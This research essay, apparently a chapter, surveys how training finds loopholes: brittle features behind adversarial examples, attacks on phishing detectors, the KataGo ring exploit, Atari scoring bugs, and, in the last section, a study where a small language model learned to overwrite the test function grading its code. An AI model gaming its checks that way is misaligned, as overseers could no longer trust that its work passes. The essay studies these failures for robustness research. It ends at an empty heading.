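Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training readily learns the weakness behind adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over images x is above zero, so that it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that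 fails this second test is non-robust, or brittle. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favors robust features.

To test this, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, and picked a class at random, say cat. They used gradients to alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". Most of the resulting labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The new network must have learned patterns in the tiny changes that also predict the class of real images.

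Some information about the true classes could have leaked into the random version. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. The researchers also ran a harder version in which every dog got the same wrong label, every cat another, and so on. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, which should have lowered accuracy on normal images, but the network still reached 43.7%. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

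The training objective has a loophole because it rewards reliance on any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see and wouldn't want a classifier to use. Brittle features are common in the training images, so training reinforces them from the start. The exact change that makes a network label a particular dog as a cat is rare, but the network commonly relies on the features altered by that change. The frequency of a pattern in the data and how well it predicts the reward are much better guides to whether training will exploit such a loophole than the rarity of the inputs that later expose it.

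The theory may not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether brittle features are useful, because the evidence comes from networks trained on labelled images. That could limit how far the theory extends to other kinds of training, but classifiers are usually trained on labelled images.

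### Shortcuts and naturally hard images

Some unwanted features are visible shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but aren't part of what the label means. Cows often stand in green pasture, so a classifier can learn to recognize cows partly by the grass. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that classifiers associated snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and bird feeders with hummingbirds. An unaltered photograph with an unusual background may be enough to trigger such errors.

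"Natural Adversarial Examples" presents 7,500 unaltered photographs that people can recognise but classifiers usually cannot. For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 pictures and removed any that either of two networks classified correctly or gave more than a 15% chance of being a dragonfly. This left 8,925, or 11%. A second filter for variety reduced these to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used for filtering, classified about 2% of the full collection correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on standard test images from the same classes, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% on the hard ones.

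The researchers chose the images for being hard, so the 2% does not measure accuracy in ordinary use. The 11% is not an error rate either, because some of the downloaded pictures may have had wrong labels or shown several objects. But this search was far weaker than one that uses gradients, because it only sorted pictures that people had already taken and kept about one in nine before the researchers narrowed the list. These failures are therefore much better evidence about ordinary use than failures on images altered with gradients.

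### What real attackers do

Even attackers, who have a motive to look for errors, may not use the stronger, gradient-based search. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 possible adversarial examples, which they then studied closely. They found simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. The most common, none of which requires gradients, were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20).

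The researchers say they can't be certain, since an image alone rarely reveals how someone made it. The pages they examined were ones the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any page that fooled it into a confident wrong answer, as a good gradient attack might. They also searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". That search could have missed attacks too, because victims may not notice or report them.

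Attackers have good reasons to choose simpler methods. They seldom have the network's weights, and the classifier is often only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defences ran separate checks for automated activity, fake accounts and suspicious behaviour before checking the content itself. The check for automated activity was meant to stop the rapid, repeated queries that a score-guided search needs, and a blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which check they had failed. When attackers do get scores, they can succeed without gradients. In a 2021 contest with seven phishing detectors that returned a probability for each submission, four teams got all ten of their pages past every detector. The winners needed 320 queries and relied on expert knowledge of web pages.

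*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients against systems that detect network intrusions. It cites earlier work led by Apruzzese and offers no new data on attackers. The evidence on attackers is thus fairly thin, but all of it suggests that even people who want to exploit a classifier tend to use whatever search takes them little effort.

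### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Developers can reduce the weakness by finding adversarial examples during training and training the classifier on them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attacks with changes of up to 4/255. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack.

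Even these models make errors that a different search can find. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which scored 79.7% on unaltered images and 62.3% under attack. It used an image generator with 130 adjustable settings to search for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labeled a lion and the other a race car. The search used no gradients. It tried 22 pictures at a time, used the classifiers' scores to choose the next 22, and stopped after at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 pictures. It produced 1,008 images, and ten people then chose between the two labels for each.

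Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. The figures are therefore useful only for comparing the four, and none did clearly better than the others. In a fairer test, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training had protected the classifiers against many small changes to existing photographs, but a search guided only by scores could still find new pictures that they and people classified differently.

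## A Go exploit that self-play never found

Ordinary classifier training includes no attacker, so a weakness can easily survive it. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself faces an opponent in every game, and any weakness gives that opponent a way to win. The Go program KataGo trained this way for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor and became much stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues found that it still had a weakness that amateurs can easily avoid.

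### How KataGo learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, uses a neural network with two main outputs. One gives a probability for each next move, and the other estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program uses both outputs to search possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. With one visit, KataGo plays straight from the network, at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network of mid-2022 was already superhuman with 128 visits.

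In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimate of winning towards the actual result. The mid-2022 network had learned from about 57 million games. If either side had captured a large group that the other failed to defend, that side would usually have won, and training would have reinforced the moves that led to the capture.

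### The passing exploit and the ring

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary in only 20 GPU-days. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo then passed as if it had already won. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, those stones stopped most of its territory from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits, and a hand-written rule against early passing also blocked it completely.

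The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and it found what they call the cyclic exploit. Early in the game, the adversary places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than 100 moves, while falling far behind elsewhere. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but its network usually estimates a better than 99% chance of winning until just before the adversary wins the game by capturing the ring.

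The second adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%.

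People can learn the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot available on a public Go server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong Go programs that lose to cyclic attacks. The adversary itself lost to a novice on the team, and after more than 2,300 public games it ranked at about a novice's level.

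### How the dedicated adversary searched

The adversary trained on about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total, so it did not succeed by playing more games. It had several advantages that self-play lacks.

KataGo never adapted to the adversary, so a weakness remained while the adversary got better at exploiting it. The adversary also learned only from its own moves, not from KataGo's.

The adversary's search also drew KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's network, which required querying the network but not access to its weights. If the network tended to ignore a threat, the search could plan moves that exploited this. In ordinary self-play, by contrast, the search increasingly favours the opponent's best replies, so a plan that depends on a blunder looks bad.

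The adversary started from random weights, so at first it would almost never have beaten a strong version of KataGo. The researchers therefore used a curriculum of progressively harder opponents: an early KataGo network without search, then later networks, and then the strongest network with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary moved to the next opponent when it won more than 50% of its games, and later 75%. This gave it wins to learn from at every stage, much as saved states let a search complete a long exploit in pieces.

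The adversary learned another exploit before the ring. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating search-free KataGo by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. It began to rely on rings at around 270 million steps, and it struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million.

A stronger starting player might have done worse. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. They stopped the run there, so it might have improved later, but the result fits the idea that a highly skilled policy can be a poor starting point for finding a particular exploit.

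### Why self-play missed it

Skill in a game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Here the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical self-play may fail to do so in games with this circular structure. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, but their adversary is a clear exception.

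Non-transitivity explains how a program can keep improving against itself and still be vulnerable to a weak, unusual player, but not why KataGo misjudges rings in particular. Researchers have tested several possible reasons.

More search helps KataGo, but in five positions taken from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

Another possible explanation is the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method could fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary retrained against it still used rings and won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore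 does not require convolution, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

The experiments also confirm that the ring itself causes the networks to misjudge positions. In one position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%, though Black was still winning. Wu's proposed explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that information travels around the ring inside the network, which then counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe.

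Tseng and colleagues think the remaining likely cause is self-play itself, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. If the network wrongly rates rings as safe, the attacker has little reason to surround one and the defender has little reason to protect it, so games rarely produce a result that would correct the error. Rings are also very uncommon in normal play. This explanation is plausible but still conjecture, since neither team trained a comparable program against more varied opponents to see whether the weakness disappeared.

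Wang and colleagues also argue that self-play tends to find easy exploits early and close them, leaving the hard ones. The evidence is mixed. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. The mid-2022 network did much better against such scripts, though one that played around the edge of the board still beat it in 45% of games when KataGo played black. The rule against early passing stopped nearly all these losses, so training had apparently reduced the passing weakness without removing it. The remaining weakness had survived millions of games of self-play, yet a dedicated adversary needed only 20 GPU-days to exploit it.

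Longer training doesn't necessarily help either. The transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and didn't appear to become less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

### Repairing the ring and finding it again

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the cyclic exploit was under way. Wu chose the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The rest of the training stayed the same. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits.

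This required surprisingly few games. KataGo's published training figures imply that it played roughly five million games in those five months, so 0.08% would be about 4,000. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent, so the true number may be higher, but it is tiny compared with the 57 million games that had not removed the weakness. Self-play could teach KataGo to defend a ring once its games included enough of them, which they had not before the change.

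But KataGo had mostly learned to defend against the rings it had seen. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against the repaired network. It still captured a ring, but along the side of the board instead of in a corner. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions:

| Adversary | KataGo network | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
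|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring | June 2022 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Retrained ring | May 2023 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| "Gift" | December 2023 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| Ring with a fixed inner shape | December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 |
| Larger, longer ring | May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 |

Each compute total includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last adversary took only 293 GPU-days of training beyond its starting point, and it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

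In the gift exploit, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The exploit works poorly when KataGo searches much beyond 1,000 visits.

While training the gift adversary, the researchers found that it had learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. They worried that it could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Counting such games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then making the penalty worse than any normal loss cut it to zero. The adversary took part in all of these games, so it had many chances to learn from stalling, whereas self-play rarely produced a ring.

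In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift exploit and the fixed-shape ring to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%. The larger ring in the table came after this repair.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The defences worked well against all the earlier adversaries when KataGo used at least 16 visits. But after the ninth round, the retrained adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. All of these attacks used rings, and a person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend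 against the others too.

KataGo learned to resist each known exploit with fairly little compute, but the defence generalised poorly to new ones. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as many as training the defences. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo robust, and the main difficulty is finding them.

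### Other positions that self-play needed help with

Rings are one of several weaknesses that Wu had to address by hand. Another is the ladder, a chase across the board in which each player has only one useful move at a time. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Go programs often misjudge whether the chased group will escape, even with thousands of visits. Wu wrote separate code that works out ladders and gives the result to KataGo's network. The network also receives liberty counts from hand-written code, because programs sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to be captured.

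Another weakness involved the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu added many of its variations to KataGo's training. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Their transformer, trained without those positions, misplayed the Flying Dagger and lost a game to the professional Ryan Li. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a second game, which the transformer won. Two games are weak evidence, but early versions of KataGo had the same weakness.

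Choosing the starting positions changes which positions self-play encounters without changing what it rewards. Jane Street's blog post *Updates and a New Run* describes training KataGo on one hard Go problem. Self-play began from positions in earlier human attempts to solve it, and KataGo received no information about the best moves. The post describes large fights and unusual shapes as blind spots of modern programs, so the developers doubted that ordinary self-play would learn the problem well. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a similar approach for 9x9 boards, with training games that started from many sampled positions. The resulting network is much stronger on 9x9 than KataGo's main networks, though some of that gain probably comes from specialising in one board size.

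These fixes depend on someone knowing where to look. Wang and colleagues write that they didn't know about the ring weakness until their adversary found it.

### Training with exploiters

A different approach is to build the search for weaknesses into training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, trained in a league of many agents. Some, called exploiters, trained to beat the main agents, which then practised against the exploiters. An exploiter doesn't have to play well against anyone else, so it can specialise in a strategy that would fail against most opponents, as the ring adversary did.

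Wang and colleagues suggest that such leagues may be more robust than self-play but need more computation. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tested a full league on Go. The nine rounds of attack and defence come closest, but in each round the defender trained against only one new adversary, and nearly all the adversaries found variations on the same exploit. A league might need much more varied exploiters.

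In games where players share a goal, an exploiter can also succeed without finding a real weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an ordinary adversary drove its partner's score to zero by refusing to collect any coins. The paper's method restricts adversaries to behaviour that would make sense with some partner. These adversaries found real weaknesses in fixed policies, and training against them produced more robust ones. Such sabotage isn't a problem in Go, because an adversary can gain only if its opponent loses.

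Exploiters can also miss real weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 settings of one attack method against each of six defences in other reinforcement learning tasks. The most effective 5% of settings overlapped little from one defence to the next, so an attack tuned for one defence could easily make another look safe. In Go, the result also depended on where the adversary started. Tseng and colleagues attacked the final network from their nine rounds with two new adversaries, and both stalled at win rates of about 5% or less at 4,096 visits. The adversary that had trained through all nine rounds won 59% of its games against the same network.

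## Two Atari games whose bugs only some methods found

The adversaries that attacked KataGo faced different versions of the program, but an Atari game is the same for every agent that plays it, so agents trained with different methods can all encounter the same bugs. Researchers have trained agents on several dozen of these games, mostly through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs a game and reports its score. In Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, some methods found bugs that others had missed.

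### A million points in one run of three

In Q*bert, the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, which improves a policy without working out which actions earned the points. Training starts from random weights, written θ. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to the 1.7 million weights of each copy, and has every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the weights towards the best 50:

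new θ = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here σε₁ is the noise in the best copy, σε₂ the noise in the next best, and so on. The shares w₁ to w₅₀ add up to 1, and the share for rank i is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), so better copies count for more.

The researchers ran this basic strategy three times, each for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors. They did the same with a more elaborate evolution strategy that OpenAI had published in 2017. Each final network then played 30 test games.

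| Q*bert run | Basic strategy, average score | OpenAI's strategy, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The best run had found a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink and added points until the score was close to a million. The researchers don't know why the game does this. The 30 test games started with different random delays, and the same network scored low in 22 of them, so the other eight account for nearly all of its average. The bug therefore appeared in one in three runs of the basic strategy, but in about 27% of the test games within that run. At a checkpoint no more than a fifth of the way through training, no run of either strategy had averaged above 8,275.

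Three runs of each strategy are too few to show that the basic one is more likely to find the bug. If both were equally likely to find it and exactly one of the six runs did, that run would use the basic strategy half the time.

### Unclipped rewards and whole games

Many Atari agents learn from clipped rewards, which count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. Clipping lets developers use the same settings across games that score very differently, but it hides the difference between large and small rewards. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards, and they think this drew agents towards high-value targets, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, for example, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear to collect points for each new one, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out.

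The researchers also scored whole games, including every life, so agents could learn strategies that spanned several lives. The basic strategy found a second exploit in Q*bert. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could do it again. If each training game had ended at the first lost life, the agent could never have learned this cycle. Clipping would have made the cycle less rewarding, because killing the enemy would have counted no more than any other scoring move.

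Whether clipping would have hidden the blinking-platform bug is less clear. If the bug's points arrive in many small amounts, the agent would still receive a reward for each one after clipping.

OpenAI's strategy also used whole games and unclipped scores in this experiment. These choices may help explain why evolution strategies found exploits that other training had missed, but they can't by themselves explain why only one of the two strategies found the bug.

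The two strategies differ in how much one lucky copy can change the network. In the basic strategy, the best of the 798 copies gets about 8% of the total weight in the update. OpenAI's strategy weights all the copies in proportion to their rank, so the best gets only about 0.25%, and the others can more easily outweigh a discovery by a single copy. This is a possible explanation, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't test it, and the difference in results could be luck.

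The basic strategy did worse in Pong, where its three runs averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8, while all three runs of OpenAI's strategy got a perfect score of 21. In Seaquest, most runs of both strategies settled on shooting from the bottom of the sea until the oxygen ran out, missing the obvious need to surface for air.

### What a very high Q*bert score can show

A later search scored even higher in Q*bert. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) tested the search phase of Go-Explore, the method that returns to saved states, on 55 Atari games. In Q*bert it averaged 999,975 points over five runs, compared with 13,455 for the average human and 26,172 for the best earlier agent in the paper's comparison.

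Eight of the 55 games had averages between 996,000 and one million, which suggests their score counters can't go any higher. If so, all five Q*bert runs must have finished within 125 points of the limit. They could have done this by using the blinking platforms, repeatedly luring enemies off the pyramid, or playing well for a long time. Ecoffet and colleagues don't give the cause, and they didn't go on to train a policy for this game.

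The same ambiguity applies to agents that learn a policy. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the average human on every game in the Atari benchmark, including Q*bert, after 100 billion frames of training. A score above the human average doesn't show whether a bug contributed to it. To find out, someone would have to watch the games or check them for the blinking platforms.

### Why early agents could not use the treasure room

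In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a network of rooms, avoiding traps and collecting keys. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player gathers gems for a limited time before the next level begins. Game enthusiasts had already recorded a bug there, the "treasure room curse". After a specific sequence of actions, the player stays in the room indefinitely, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

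People had therefore shown that the exploit existed, but most agents never got near the room. The game can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards, so an agent that starts at random seldom gets any feedback. Exploration can also keep an agent from completing a route it has already learned, a problem Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment. If any random action ruins the attempt, an agent that knows a 500-action route perfectly but acts at random 1% of the time will complete it only 0.99^500 of the time, or about 0.7%. If it stops acting at random, it will arrive more often but won't discover anything new there.

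Agents without a novelty bonus scored at most 2,500. The best agents with one averaged about 11,500, and one of them finished the first level in 10% of its runs. These agents must have passed through the treasure room, but their highest score was 17,500, so none can have stayed there collecting gems for long. An agent has to reach the room and then happen on the right sequence of actions to trigger the bug.

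### How a search with saved states found the curse

Go-Explore makes both steps easier. Its search phase uses no neural network. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, and groups those that look alike when the program shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels. The program picks an entry from the archive, restores the game to that moment and plays random actions for up to 100 steps, adding any new situation to the archive. If it reaches a known situation with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.

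The replacement rule suits an exploit that can be rewarded repeatedly. Once one route has triggered the curse, each further gem gives a better route to a situation already in the archive, and later exploration can continue from there without having to reach the room or trigger the bug again.

As noted earlier, this bug appeared in the best route of 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times in their original 2019 experiments. The 89% rate counts only each finishing run's best route, so it doesn't measure how often attempts in the treasure room triggered the bug.

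The curse disappeared from the best routes when the researchers gave the search more information. In another 50 runs, the program grouped situations by the player's position, room, level and keys. It also favoured the highest level reached so far, cutting an entry's chance of selection tenfold for each level below that. Every run finished at least seven levels and so passed through several treasure rooms, but none of the highest-scoring routes used the curse. The bug was just as available as before, but the search could now score more by finishing levels. These runs averaged 148,220 points, compared with 57,439 for the original search.

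For the original search, the researchers trained a policy only after removing the routes that used the curse. They used PPO, starting the agent near the end of a successful route and moving the starting point back as it improved. PPO rewarded the agent for its score and didn't force it to copy the route. Even so, the five resulting policies finished the first level in 99.8% of test games, which they couldn't have done if they had stayed in the treasure room. Ordinary training can evidently miss a known, high-scoring bug when it starts from examples that don't use it. The agent may also have had little chance to discover how many points the curse yields, because this kind of training ends attempts that fall behind the example.

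### Bugs that only strong agents reach

Two other bugs affected Montezuma's Revenge only once agents had become good at it. In one, the score counter rolls over when it passes one million, and the Arcade Learning Environment reads the drop as a reward of −1 million. An agent can't gain from this bug, but it could learn to stop scoring just below the limit. Before Go-Explore, no agent had come close to a million points. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed the bug before training agents that averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of about 1.2 million.

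The other bug, which isn't in the original game, stops a player on the last life from reaching the next level. It became a problem for a version of Go-Explore that learns a policy for returning to earlier situations instead of restoring them. The game has no penalty for losing a life, and a player who dies reappears at the entrance to the room. The agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to the entrance faster, so it often reached the treasure room on its last life and could go no further.

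The researchers solved this by ending each training game at the first death. As with the Q*bert agent that jumped off the pyramid, whether the agent could benefit from sacrificing a life depended on when the game ended. Choosing when a game ends can remove a whole class of exploits or make them possible.

### A new loop in a much-studied game

By 2026, Montezuma's Revenge had been a standard test of exploration for about ten years, but Mhammedi and Cohan still came across a reward loop that nobody had documented. It occurs in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely.

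Their search uses 128 copies of the game, in four groups of 32. Each copy plays random actions for a few steps at a time. A copy that loses a life restarts from the group's leader, the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy in the least familiar situation. At the end of each round, the whole group restarts from its leader. Any group whose best score is below the overall best then restarts from the overall leader.

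These rules can turn an exploit found by one of the 128 copies into the starting point for all of them in a single round. If one copy discovers the loop and takes the lead, its own group continues from that point at the end of the round, and groups with lower scores join it at the start of the next. Each further trip around the loop increases the lead, unless another copy finds something that scores more.

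Mhammedi and Cohan prevented this by having the program compare part of the screen with stored pictures of the room, and check for sudden movement near the rope, whenever a copy receives a reward. If it detects both a match and movement, it treats the copy as dead, so the copy can't become the leader. Go-Explore had searched the same game hundreds of times with saved states, so its runs either missed the loop or contained it without anyone noticing.

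The researchers also screened for the treasure room curse when they tested their trained policies, discarding any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. They did not screen out another shortcut, in which some of their best policies waited near the first room for its key to reappear instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. This sometimes let the policies finish levels faster. Mhammedi and Cohan consider this a feature of the game, since some levels require the player to use that key several times. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the game's designers wanted, but it shows that a shortcut can persist through policy training if nobody removes it.

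### When better exploration makes a bug common

For a bug in a distant room, the propensity p has two parts. Let r be the chance that an agent reaches the room in a given game, and c the chance that it triggers the bug once there:

p = r × c

Suppose c is 1 in 1,000. If the agent reaches the room in one game in a million, p is one in a billion, and a run of a million games probably won't contain the exploit. If a better exploration method gets the agent there in half its games, p rises to 1 in 2,000, and the same run will contain about 500 examples. The exploit is then common enough for training to reinforce, even though c hasn't changed.

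If earlier agents seldom reached the place where an exploit works, years without seeing it are therefore weak evidence that a stronger agent won't find it. They are better evidence if the earlier agents went there often. A forecast should estimate r and c separately. Recording which rooms an agent visits is enough to estimate r, even if no agent has ever triggered the bug.

Exploration also improves as an agent gains skill. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this in the version of Go-Explore that learns a policy, comparing exploring with the policy to exploring with random actions. Both methods found new situations at about the same rate early in training, but by the end the policy had found about four times as many. So r can rise within a single run.

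Searches that use saved states have had a large advantage in reaching distant rooms, but ordinary training is catching up. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer on a single continuous stream of play. Wayfarer discovers skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room, by working out which parts of the game are hard to move between. It achieved the best results of any agent trained on a single stream across ten difficult Atari games, with some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge.

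Wayfarer also avoids clipping. It compresses its estimates of future reward with a function close to a square root, so 10,000 expected points still count for about three times as much as 1,000. Clipping wouldn't make the treasure room safe, though, because a clipped agent would still receive +1 for every gem, and the gems never run out. Developers who train an agent that regularly reaches the room should check how long it stays there before treating a higher score as progress.

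## Coding tasks with planted loopholes

A language model that writes programs can encounter a loophole on every attempt, because the same checking program often grades all its answers, whereas an Atari agent has to reach the treasure room before it can trigger the bug there. Several research groups have planted a working loophole in a coding environment, trained a model there without asking it to cheat, and recorded whether exploits spread. Because they know the loophole was open throughout, a run without exploits is also informative.

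In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to replace its own tests in every run, but in another, larger models from the same family mostly ignored 26 kinds of exploit.

### A test function that the model could replace

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The model wrote Python solutions to 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each prompt ended with the name of the function that would test the solution. The model's code ran in the same environment as the tests, so a function with that name in the model's answer replaced the real one. The prompt did not mention this or any way to cheat.

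A correct solution earned 3 points, and so did a wrong one that passed the model's replacement tests. Properly formatted code earned another half point. The researchers counted an answer as an exploit only if it passed the model's tests and failed the real ones. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers.

The researchers then ran GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. In all three runs, exploits outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained models exploited the loophole in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The untrained model and models trained without the loophole exploited it in about 0% of answers. The researchers changed the test function's name for this evaluation, so the trained models had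 learned more than to write one particular name. Some of their replacement functions checked nothing, some checked only the easiest examples, and some printed results without comparing them with the right answers.

At a rate of 0.09%, the model attempts an exploit about once every four steps. If the rate had stayed there, the model would have made only about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps, so training must have been raising the rate well before exploits became dominant. The earlier estimate of 6/p tries, which assumes that every exploit earns a reward and raises its own probability by 20%, gives about 6,700 answers, or 26 steps. The real runs took three to four times as long, which is plausible because real updates can be weaker and some attempts fail. The starting rate was about eight times the rate of empty answers that Lyu and colleagues measured in a smaller Qwen model.

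### Other prompts and loopholes

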